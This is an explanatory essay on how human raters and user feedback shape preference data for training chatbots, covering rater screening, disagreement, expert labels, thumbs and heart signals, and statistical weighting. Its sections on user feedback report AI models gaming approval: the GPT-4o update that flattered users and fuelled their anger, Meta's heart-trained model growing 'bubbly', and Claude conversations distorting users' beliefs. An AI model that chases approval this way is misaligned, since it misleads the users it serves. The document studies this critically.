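The researchers selected raters by how they wrote. They guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges, and they found writing easier to check than labels. They assessed only the most prolific MTurk workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. From these they made a list of "select" workers whom they kept on throughout the research. They banned a small number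 of others for very poor work.

This method lets people with unusual opinions stay if they express themselves well, but it tends to lose people who work slowly or write plainly. Someone who asks short, practical questions may use a chatbot much as many customers do, but her conversations would not look sophisticated. The selection therefore probably made the pool less like ordinary users, though in a different way than OpenAI's selection did.

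It also gave a few people a great deal of influence, because training weighted every comparison equally. If 20 raters produce 80% of the data, each contributes 4% of the total on average.

The researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 examples, which they suspect were unrepresentative of the data. The two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, which the researchers call poor. That rate is below OpenAI's cut-off, though the two companies used different items. Like OpenAI's test, the comparison doesn't show whether raters who disagreed were careless or had a different idea of what is helpful.

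Anthropic told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward answers that were honest as well as helpful. The raters still often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, because they were somewhat careless or at least did not check. Clicking an address once would have shown that it was broken, but Anthropic had not expected raters to do much fact-checking.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the Slack channel that Coyne criticises was a way to make sure pay was fair and to hear about problems, so passing on researchers' opinions does not seem to have been its main purpose.

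### How raters change after they are hired

After choosing its raters, OpenAI introduced them to the project and gave them detailed instructions for each task, which it revised as the work went on. It kept the team small so that the researchers could communicate closely with people who were doing the job full-time. Coyne cites a 2019 project in which Ziegler and colleagues explained the task to raters partly through about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had made themselves.

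Training changes the pool even if few people drop out at this stage, because it makes the remaining raters judge more like the designers. This helps users if the instructions reflect what users want. Training can also teach raters to notice things that no user would care about, because users have not read the instructions.

Raters also change with experience. Anthropic discouraged its raters from repeating themselves, and suspects that those who had done the task many times drifted towards more esoteric conversations. It also suggests that their expectations may have risen after they used better models. After a few months, a rater may mark down a disappointing answer that a new user might think normal, or may no longer notice a fault that she sees every day.

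Developers discard some labels as well as screening out some raters. Anthropic's raters could indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, and Anthropic discarded every comparison marked with the weakest preference. This removes a lot of guesswork, but also cases in which a rater correctly saw that two answers were about equally good.

### Two open datasets

In 2024, the chip company Nvidia released HelpSteer2 and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released MultiPref, two datasets that used larger pools of raters than InstructGPT. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgements behind both for *Diverging Preferences*. Most of the prompts came from real users' conversations with chatbots, but hired raters judged the answers.

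| Dataset | Supplier | Raters | Main conditions | Average share of the labels per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Upwork and Scale AI | About 40 | Four-part screening test | 2.5% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | MTurk and Upwork | About 20 produced 80% of the data | Living in the US (for MTurk); quality of writing | 4% for each of the 20 |
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | About 1,000 | Fluent English; living in the US | 0.1% |
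| MultiPref | Prolific, a site that recruits research participants | 189 | Fluent English; education used as a sign of expertise | 0.5% |

HelpSteer2 used a thousand American raters, so one eccentric or careless rater can do little damage to the data. But hiring another thousand Americans would not show what users in Nigeria or India think of an answer. MultiPref did not require raters to live in the United States, but it used university degrees to help decide who qualified. This probably made its raters more like the researchers who designed it than like chatbot users in general.

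MultiPref collected four judgements of each item and HelpSteer2 collected three to five, so Zhang and colleagues could see where raters disagreed. After setting aside cases where no rater had more than a slight preference, they found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The two rates are hard to compare because MultiPref's raters chose between answers, while HelpSteer2's scored each answer separately.

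Nvidia left items with high disagreement out of the public version of HelpSteer2, reducing the dataset from about 12,000 pairs to about 10,000. Even if a rater with unusual tastes had met every condition, worked carefully and stayed in the pool, the published data would still have lost many of the items on which she differed from the others.

Was that disagreement just careless work? Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and concluded that more than 75% of disagreements were influenced by differences in style, complexity or the reading of an unclear prompt. Length was the most common factor, playing a part in 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Factual errors and other faults in the answers mattered in 14% and 24%. (A disagreement could have several causes.)

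This makes it less plausible that disagreement is mostly noise, but does not rule it out. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and answers, apparently without asking the raters. If a rater clicks at random on a pair in which one answer is much longer, the result looks like a difference of opinion about length. Comparing each rater's choices across many such pairs would be a better test, because a rater who prefers short answers should keep choosing them.

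### Doctors, lawyers and programmers

As models improve, their mistakes become harder for an ordinary rater to spot, so developers have a reason to pay for specialists. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) names Turing and Mercor among the companies that have started supplying human-made data. Both are known for recruiting skilled professionals.

When raters lack knowledge, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to prefer wrong answers, as an example from Anthropic's 2022 work shows. Someone asks how American presidential elections work. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a Google search. The other is fluent and detailed, but it gives the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538) and the number needed to win as 250 (it is 270). The reward model strongly preferred the wrong answer. Its three most confident mistakes on this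 set of tests were all preferences for an impressive but misleading answer over an admission of ignorance.

The raters may not be entirely to blame, because Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading answer themselves and the reward model had been trained only on text written by models. Still, a reward model trained on the judgments of people who rarely check facts is unlikely to learn to penalise convincing errors.

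Many users would probably have made the same choice unless someone told them about the mistake. But the user presumably asked in order to learn how elections work, so a specialist's label can be closer to what she wanted even if it differs from what she would have clicked. A specialist may therefore represent a user better than another user could on questions of accuracy.

The advantage doesn't extend to everything else about an answer. Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back. One answer surveys the law and its exceptions, and the other drafts a letter to the landlord and gives a deadline for sending it. If the deadline is wrong, a lawyer may notice, but the tenant almost certainly won't. If both answers are correct, the lawyer may prefer the survey because it is more complete, while the tenant wants the letter. A lawyer may also know the law of only one country, while the question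 could come from anywhere.

Doctors have a similar problem standing in for patients, as in the blood test example. Programmers are probably closer to the people they represent, since many requests for code come from other programmers. But an experienced engineer may be bored by an explanation that a beginner needs. Zhang and colleagues found that about 10% of disagreements in each dataset involved how much technical knowledge an answer assumed. In such cases, a pool of only specialists would tend to favour the more technical answer, and its members might agree almost completely.

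A preference label also does not record why the rater chose an answer. If a doctor chooses an answer for its accuracy and it is also full of jargon, the reward model may learn to favour both accuracy and jargon. It would be safer to ask the doctor only whether each answer is correct, and to ask people who resemble the users which of the correct answers they prefer. The developer should also check that each rater's expertise fits the question, since a graduate degree in history does not help someone judge a statement about ferritin.

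### What companies reveal about their raters

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information about their main models. One item covers how the company pays the people behind its five largest sources of human-made training data, where they are located and what labour protections they have. Two others cover what those sources are and what instructions the workers received. All three are among the twelve items about how companies acquire data.

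| Company | Items met, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 12 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 |
| Writer | 7 |
| Google, Meta | 4 each |
| Anthropic | 3 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each |
| OpenAI | 1 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 |

The companies that scored zero therefore failed all three items about human-made data, and OpenAI met at most one. In 2022, OpenAI published its screening criteria, its cut-offs and a survey of its raters' backgrounds.

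Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, and the average score fell 17 points to 41 out of 100. The lower average may partly reflect a harder test, since 55 of the 100 items were new and some of the others were stricter. The scores also cover models current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer ones have since replaced.

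Even a perfect score would not show whether a company's raters resemble its users. The item on workers covers their pay, location and protections, but not their age, education or languages, how many people applied, or why the company rejected some applicants. A disclosure may not describe any raters, as in 2024, when several companies stated that they had used no human labour to create their training data.

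An outsider would also need to know who the users are. Wan and colleagues have five items on usage data, one of which requires statistics on where in the world people use the model. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI met none of them. Even if these companies had fully described their raters, readers would have had no published figures on users' locations to compare with that description.

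Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 covers the pay and conditions of the company's workers, which affect the quality of the labels, as the MTurk workers with the slow models showed. To judge whom the labels represent, readers would also need to know how many people applied, how many failed each test, and whether those who failed tended to disagree with the designers about the same things. A company could publish all of this without identifying any raters.

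## Using users' own choices as labels

A company that is unsure whom its raters represent could collect preferences from its users instead. Many chatbots let people react to an answer or choose between two, and users know why they made a request, while raters have to guess. In Google's experiments, people judged results for their own searches somewhat better than strangers did. But Google paid those people to compare results, whereas ordinary users are trying to get something done and have no duty to judge carefully.

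### What each signal records

| Signal | What the developer records | Who supplies it | What that person knows when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, or a heart | A verdict on one answer | Users who feel like reacting | What she wanted, but often not whether the answer is right |
| Choice between two answers inside a chatbot | Which answer to her own request she picked | Users whom the product asks, if they respond | The same, and what one alternative looked like |
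| Vote on a public comparison site | Which of two models' answers she preferred | Anyone who visits the site | Why she typed the prompt, which may only be to test the models |
| Behaviour, such as rephrasing the request | What she did next | Everyone who uses the product | Perhaps not even that the developer treats her behaviour as a label |

A choice between two answers fits the Bradley–Terry formula directly. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, give the example of ChatGPT's comparison mode, in which a user occasionally sees two responses to her own request and picks the one she prefers. A thumbs-up is harder to use because there is no rejected answer to compare it with. Like a rater's choice, it doesn't record a reason. Someone who asked about a blood test might press it because the explanation was clear, or because the news was better than he had feared.

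LMArena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Her vote is a first-party label if she asked a real question that she needed answered, but if she made up a riddle to trick the models, it shows only which answer impressed her.

Recording behaviour requires no extra effort from users, but behaviour is harder to interpret. If a patient replies "say that more simply", the first answer probably failed him. But people also rephrase a request because a good answer helped them see what they wanted to ask, and some people who get a bad answer give up and phone a friend instead of rephrasing.

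Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a model on the hearts that people attach to its chatbot's answers. They considered other signals, including whether a user continues the conversation or comes back the next day. They chose hearts partly because these went with continued use. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that she was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The equivalent figure for thumbs-up was 5%. (People who like a product from the start may simply do more of both.)

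Meta's reward model learned to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Every answer without one counted as a negative example, although only about one message in a thousand got a heart. An answer that a user liked but didn't heart therefore counted the same as one the user disliked.

### Who bothers to react

People who react to answers may want different things from people who don't. Suppose a chatbot gives flattering answers. Of its users, 30% like the flattery and click thumbs-up on 4% of occasions. The other 70% dislike it, and click thumbs-down on 1% of occasions. Then

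share of clicks that approve = (0.30 × 0.04) / (0.30 × 0.04 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.012 / 0.019 ≈ 63%

Fewer than a third of users like the flattery, but nearly two thirds of the clicks are thumbs-up. Collecting more clicks would not correct this. A million answers would produce about 19,000 clicks, enough to measure the share of thumbs-up to within a percentage point of 63%. With these click rates, any answer that more than a fifth of users liked would get mostly thumbs-up.

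These figures are invented, and the bias would be reversed if annoyed users clicked more often than satisfied ones. The bias does less harm when a developer compares two versions of a model. If 40% of users liked a new version and the click rates stayed the same, approval would rise from 63% to 73% of clicks, and the developer would correctly conclude that the new version was more popular. But a new version may also change who clicks. A developer can sometimes correct for such differences by weighting the responses, if it can learn something about the users who didn't click.

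Han and colleagues found that hearts on Meta's chatbot clustered in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and "AI bonding", and that people often used them to end a chat warmly. A reward model trained on hearts therefore learns little about what users want from other kinds of responses, such as an explanation of a tax bill.

The mix of people who react can also change without anyone noticing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's model Claude that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The paper warns that these differ from ordinary conversations and may more often be troubling. It also suggests that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will react to mistakes, so other kinds of conversation will make up a larger share of the feedback even if they have not become more common.

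A company that asks its chatbot's users to choose between two answers can decide which users to ask, though they can ignore the question. LMArena can't choose its voters. They sought out a site for comparing AI models, so they probably know and care more about AI than most users do.

### Careless choices

A user who wants to get back to work may pick an answer at random. Random choices weaken a preference without reversing it. If careful users choose A three times in four, and half of all choices are random, A still wins 62.5% of the time. The gap between the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula falls from about 1.1 points to about 0.5.

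Companies can test paid raters with questions to which they already know the answer, or ask them the same thing twice. Cai and Li point out that neither check suits users, who write their own prompts and have no obligation to repeat themselves. They propose taking the two answers from different models, one better than the other. An attentive user should choose the better model's answer more often than a careless one:

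P(user chooses the better model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the better model's answer, and η is a user's attentiveness, from 0 (always guessing) to 1 (fully attentive). If μ is 0.9, a user with η = 1 chooses the better model's answer 90% of the time, a user with η = 0.25 chooses it 60% of the time, and a user who always guesses chooses it 50% of the time.

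The developer sees only the choices, so it has to estimate attentiveness from them. Cai and Li do this with an expectation-maximisation algorithm. Suppose it starts from the assumption that half of users are attentive and choose the better model 90% of the time, while the other half guess. The first step calculates how likely each user is to be attentive. Someone who chose the better model 8 times out of 10 has about an 82% probability of being attentive, and someone who chose it 6 times out of 10 has about a 5% probability. The second step updates the starting estimates to fit these results. If these were the only two users, the estimated share of attentive users would fall from 50% to about 43%, the average of the two probabilities. The full version also estimates how attentive each type of user is. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing, and the developer can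 then drop the users who seem least attentive.

To test this, Cai and Li simulated 400 users, each making 50 choices. A reward model stood in for the users' taste. With probability η, a simulated user chose the answer that the reward model scored higher, and otherwise chose at random. Cai and Li dropped the 20% of users who seemed least attentive, trained a language model on the remaining choices, and compared it with one trained on all of them. They measured how often each beat the model they had started from. Filtering raised this win rate in all four comparisons by 1 to 6 percentage points, in one case from 58% to 64%.

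The method works only if one model is clearly better than the other. When both answers came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%. If Cai and Li had known each simulated user's true attentiveness, filtering would have raised it to 67%. So a developer using the method has to show users some answers from a weaker model.

Like a screening test, the filter can reject careful people with different taste. If a beginner reads both answers closely but prefers the weaker model's answer about half the time because it is shorter and plainer, the algorithm will classify her as guessing. Cai and Li's test could not reveal this problem because all 400 simulated users had the same taste. Cai and Li suggest grouping users, or taking the prompts into account, when μ might differ between users.

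Users' choices alone also can't separate μ from attentiveness. Someone who chooses the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6, or barely attentive with a μ of 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to estimate μ, so third-party judges would help decide which users' choices count.

### Answers that users like but that don't serve them

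Even a representative group of careful users may approve of something that is bad for them. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

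The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The other changes involved the model's memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. OpenAI does not report results from training the model without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

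Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results from users over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The testers were judging on other people's behalf, and they noticed something that the users' ratings had not shown. However, they had not explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI monitored over the two days after the release, before it decided that something was wrong.

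OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That aim is sensible, but Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a product, can be much harder to predict from a model's answers. People may also keep using a chatbot because they have come to depend on it.

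Meta's experiment shows more directly what happens when a developer trains a model to win approval. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model, one with no weight on hearts, one with a little, and one with as much weight on hearts as on safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them than the version with none. If about 1 message in 1,000 got a heart without the weighting, about 1.3 did with it. The model's tone also became more positive and "bubbly", while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When Meta trained the model too hard to get hearts, it learned to end messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

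The reward model trained on hearts also sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped. Meta instead relied on a separate safety reward model that it had trained on experts' labels.

*Who's in Charge?* found a similar pattern in users' ratings of Claude. The study used another model to find conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions, for example by declaring that their partner was a narcissist. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They also did so when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice or wording in ways that didn't reflect their values, as their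 regret often showed. A rating may therefore depend a great deal on whether the user gives it before or after seeing the results of the advice.

This evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, so the user may have been approving of something else in it, and nobody knows how he would have rated a more cautious reply. The researchers also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic-style training would use to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest did not make such behaviour much more or less common. Users' liking for these conversations therefore does not necessarily carry over fully to the trained model.

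In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people in distress vented or asked for advice. It answered each post as itself, as a close friend and as a therapist. Both roles made the answers more soothing, but the model agreed with the poster's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist, and with the poster's moral judgements 7 points more often.

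Those figures come from two AI models, which judged nearly 9,000 answers. Two clinically trained people checked 60 of them, and 94 American adults recruited through Prolific also rated a sample. The Prolific raters detected only 18 of the 30 cases where both clinically trained judges found that the answer endorsed the poster's view. They also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

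The people who wrote the Reddit posts did not take part, so what the paper calls user preference is the preference of paid strangers reading about someone else's trouble. The result is therefore as much a warning about ordinary raters as about users. The posters might have been better at spotting an answer that took their side too readily, because they knew what had happened, or worse at it, because they wanted to be right. The clinically trained judges did not agree closely on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. Chi and colleagues also did not measure whether any answer left anyone worse off, which matters because taking someone's side can be the right response when another person has treated them badly.

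### What people reward in seven datasets

A developer that already has a preference dataset can analyse it to find out what the people choosing seem to have liked. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) do this without deciding beforehand what to look for. They convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. The result captures how the two answers differ, but a person can't read it. So they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns 32 features and rebuilds each difference from only about four of them. This restriction encourages each feature to correspond to one recognisable difference, such as whether an answer uses emojis.

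A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what sets the answers apart. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match its values. Finally, they estimate how each remaining feature relates to people's choices:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in their lengths, and σ turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on the recorded choices sets α, β and γ. A positive β means answers with more of the feature tend to be chosen, and including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit only because it makes answers longer.

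The features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as an ordinary reward model did. In one dataset, raters had explained some of their choices in writing. Of these explanations, 60% matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives examples from five of the datasets, with the change in an answer's chance of winning in percentage points. It omits PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture, which the paper covers in less detail.

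| Dataset | Whose choices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to the site | Headings, lists and bold type +19; refusing the request −31 |
| Reddit | Readers voting on other people's comments | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance +10; slang or informal language +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's raters of 2022 | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question +7; helping with violent or illegal requests −14 |
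| PRISM | Participants encouraged to discuss contentious topics | Neutral, formal tone +9; declining to give an opinion −14 |
| Community Alignment | Raters with the same instructions as PRISM's | Practical steps instead of abstract advice +17; stressing sustainability −34 |

The researchers compared the datasets directly by having a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison.

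The difference between the datasets may not mean that Reddit users are more fun-loving than Anthropic's raters, because the requests and the available answers also differed. The Reddit answers are comments by other people, and most of the voters are onlookers who didn't ask for help. If someone's boiler has broken, a good joke may entertain a thousand readers without helping her fix it. The same readers might want no jokes from a chatbot when their own boilers break. Movva and colleagues also used only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the losing one, which favours comments with broad appeal.

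Differences in prompts alone can make groups with the same preferences appear to disagree. Suppose everyone prefers a refusal 10% of the time when a request is harmless and 80% of the time when it is dangerous. A group whose requests are 80% harmless and 20% dangerous will choose refusals in 24% of its comparisons. A group with the reverse mix will choose them in 66%.

Something like this probably explains the result on sustainability. About three quarters of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so they seem unlikely to be hostile to environmental concerns in general. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the person had asked. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, including answers to questions about the environment.

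The way a developer generates the answers also matters, because raters can't show a preference between two qualities if both answers always have the same one. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and often differed in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's came from a single model instructed to express diverse values.

The result on refusals at LMArena is harder to explain away. Movva and colleagues checked the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that one model correctly refused a toxic request, the other often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the response that didn't refuse. But people who type such a request into a site for testing models presumably want to see it answered, and many people who would never type it may not. To find out how much of the difference comes from the people, researchers would have to show both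 groups the same pairs under the same instructions.

A developer may decide not to follow these votes, whatever the explanation for them. When Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 votes most strongly linked to this feature, a reward model trained on the altered data scored 46% on a safety test instead of 9%. Guessing would score 25%. The model's other results did not measurably change. In Coyne's terms, the altered labels are an extension of the designers' judgement. Reversing the votes seems right for requests to help with violence, but the altered labels no longer record what users preferred.

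### What users know and what raters can check

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that adds up her unpaid invoices, and it gives her two to choose from. She knows how her spreadsheet is laid out and whether a half-paid invoice counts as unpaid. A rater would have to guess, and might prefer a formula that solves a slightly different problem. If the user tries both formulas before choosing, she can also see whether either fails on her own figures.

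A user choosing between spreadsheet formulas may pick one before trying them. Even if she tries them, a formula that fails only when a customer has paid twice could give the right total for months. A rater who knows spreadsheets and has an hour to test unusual cases would be much more likely to find the fault. A rater would also be much more likely than a user to catch a wrong date in a history essay or a citation to a study that does not exist, provided the developer pays the rater to check sources instead of just reading.

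Users have a clearer advantage on matters of taste. Most of Community Alignment's raters preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. They predicted a rater's other choices slightly better after learning her taste in formatting from up to 16 of her conversations. A stranger could not have supplied that information, and being wrong about it would do little harm.

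Having experts check accuracy while users judge everything else works less well for a user who has just described a quarrel with her sister. She knows more about the quarrel than any rater, but the response she prefers now may not be the one she is later glad to have received. The developer could ask her again a month later, when she knows how things turned out, but only some users would reply, and they might not be typical.

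## How to test whether a rater pool represents its users

People who answer a company's follow-up questions may differ from those who ignore them, and people who judge answers for pay may differ from both. Survey researchers have studied such differences for decades, and a developer can borrow most of its methods from them. (Representing users here means resembling them, not having authority to act for them.) A reasonable test has five steps:

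1. Name the target population.
2. Find out who is in it.
3. Compare the pool's make-up with the population's, and correct for differences where possible.
4. Compare the pool's judgements with those of some people from the population.
5. State how much uncertainty remains.

Step 4 requires the developer to get judgements from real members of the population, which makes it the hardest step and the most tempting to skip.

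### Current users, possible users or everyone affected

Suppose a company's chatbot often helps people who rent their homes. The company could test its raters against any of three populations.

| Target | Who belongs to it | Where to learn its make-up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current users | Tenants who already use the chatbot | The company's records and surveys of its users | The group changes as the product spreads |
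| Possible users | Also tenants who have never tried it, or who gave up on it | Census figures and housing surveys | Nobody has seen what they would ask |
| Everyone affected | Also landlords who receive letters it has drafted | No single source | Deciding how much each person's view should count |

A pool can match current users and still miss a serious fault. If the chatbot writes poor Polish, few Polish-speaking tenants will use it, so a pool that matches its users will include few people who could point this out. A tenant may also like a letter that threatens legal action, while the landlord who receives it does not. The company can't look up how much the landlord's view should count, so it has to decide this before it chooses raters.

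The developer also has to decide whether to count people or requests. Someone who sends fifty messages a day counts as one user but fifty requests. Raters can likewise be counted by person or by label. The *Community Alignment* dataset had 3,603 raters in five countries. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the typical rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. A pool like this could match its users if the developer counts raters but not if it counts labels.

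A match can also go out of date. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset in late 2023. By September 2025, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. Many possible users had become current users. The group's stated preferences changed much less. When shown the instructions they had written for an ideal AI in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, though people may be inclined to agree with something they wrote themselves.

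### Who the users are, and which of them a pool can reach

Companies hold records about their users, but these have gaps. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) studied users of Microsoft's search engine, using the ages they gave when they registered. The researchers also predicted each person's age and gender from past searches, and discarded anyone whose registration details didn't match. Of the remaining users, 13% were aged 18 to 34 and 45% were 55 to 74. A pool like InstructGPT's, with about three quarters of its raters under 35, would have matched these users badly. But the figures cover only Americans searching in English on desktops and laptops, and the check probably removed people whose interests were unusual for their age.

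A rater pool can miss some of a model's users in three ways. Poor coverage means some users had no chance of joining the pool. For example, a developer that recruits from its account holders cannot reach people who use its model only through another firm's product. Self-selection means people decide for themselves whether to take part, as they do when they join a site for paid studies. Non-response means the developer invited particular people and some did not answer.

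Of the 1,500 people who took part in PRISM, 530 (35%) returned for PRISM-X. In 2023, 25.3% of those who later returned had called themselves very familiar with language models, compared with 28% of the full group, which implies roughly 29% of those who did not return. The small gap suggests that the two groups were similarly familiar with language models, but they may still have differed in taste.

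The type of sample determines which of these problems a developer has to worry about:

- **Random sample.** The developer draws names by chance from a list, so that everyone on it has a known probability of selection. This removes self-selection at the stage of drawing names, but people missing from the list have no chance of selection, and those selected can still refuse.
- **Quota sample.** The developer accepts volunteers until it has a set number from each group, such as 50 women over 55. The sample matches the population on the traits with quotas, and may differ from it on everything else.
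- **Convenience sample.** The developer takes whoever is easiest to get. InstructGPT's raters were a convenience sample that OpenAI then screened.

Sampling theory gives the margin of error for a random sample in which everyone responds. If half of 1,000 randomly chosen users prefer an answer, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. Developers can calculate the same figure for a quota or convenience sample, but they must then assume that the volunteers are like the people who didn't volunteer.

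### Weighting the pool

If a group is too small in the pool, the developer can count its members' judgements more heavily. The weight for group g is

w(g) = g's share of the population / g's share of the pool

Suppose a pool of 1,000 raters compares answers X and Y. The pool is 80% group A and 20% group B, while the users are split evenly between the two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
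|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of users | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Weight | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | |
| Raters who prefer X | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Raters who prefer X, after weighting | 70% | 30% | 50% |

X looks like a clear winner before weighting, but users seem evenly split after it. The choice of target population matters just as much. If group B made up 70% of possible users and 80% of everyone affected, the same votes would give X 42% when weighted to possible users and 38% when weighted to everyone affected.

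Weighting has a cost, because the result now depends heavily on 200 people. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula estimates how many equally weighted raters would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The sums run over all the raters. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so n_eff is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640. The margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 4. If only 20 of the 1,000 raters came from group B, each would need a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would fall to about 78. If no raters came from group B, weighting could not correct for its absence.

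In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether this correction carries over to a trained model. They imagined a population in which half the people are quicker than the rest to find a tweet offensive. They simulated labels for 3,000 tweets from a pool that under-represented this more sensitive half, with three labels from it for every six from the less sensitive half. The formula gives the less sensitive group's labels a weight of 0.75 and the more sensitive group's a weight of 1.5, which is twice as much, so they used each of the more sensitive group's labels twice.

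A model trained on the uneven labels gave poor estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive. Copying the labels made its estimates almost as good as those of a model trained on a balanced pool. All the models were about equally good at the yes-or-no question of whether a tweet was offensive, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem with the pool. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, copying labels didn't help overall, though it seemed to help on tweets the original raters had disagreed on.

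These results show that weighting can reduce bias in training under favourable conditions. Eckman and colleagues built the simulation so that group membership was the only source of bias, and their simulated pool members were typical of their groups. With real raters, as they point out, weighting reduces bias only if the traits used to set the weights are related to the labels, and raters sometimes give false information about themselves.

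### When weighting makes the estimate worse

Suppose group B is people over 55. People that age who sign up for paid online work may be unusually comfortable with computers, and only 30% of them prefer X, a slow step-by-step answer. Among all users over 55, 50% prefer it. If group A's raters are typical of group A, the true figure for all users is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%. Weighting moved the result from 62%, which was nearly right, to 50%, which is ten points too low.

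The raw figure was close because two errors partly cancelled. Having too few people from group B raised it by 6 points, and having unusual people from group B lowered it by 4. Weighting removed the first error but increased the second to 10 points by giving those unusual people more influence. The margin of error was also misleading, since the range around the weighted result was 46% to 54%, well below the true figure of 60%.

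Weighting is still often worth doing, because raters who share a trait with some users may well share some of their views. But a developer can't tell from the pool alone whether weighting has helped, so it needs to ask some of group B's users.

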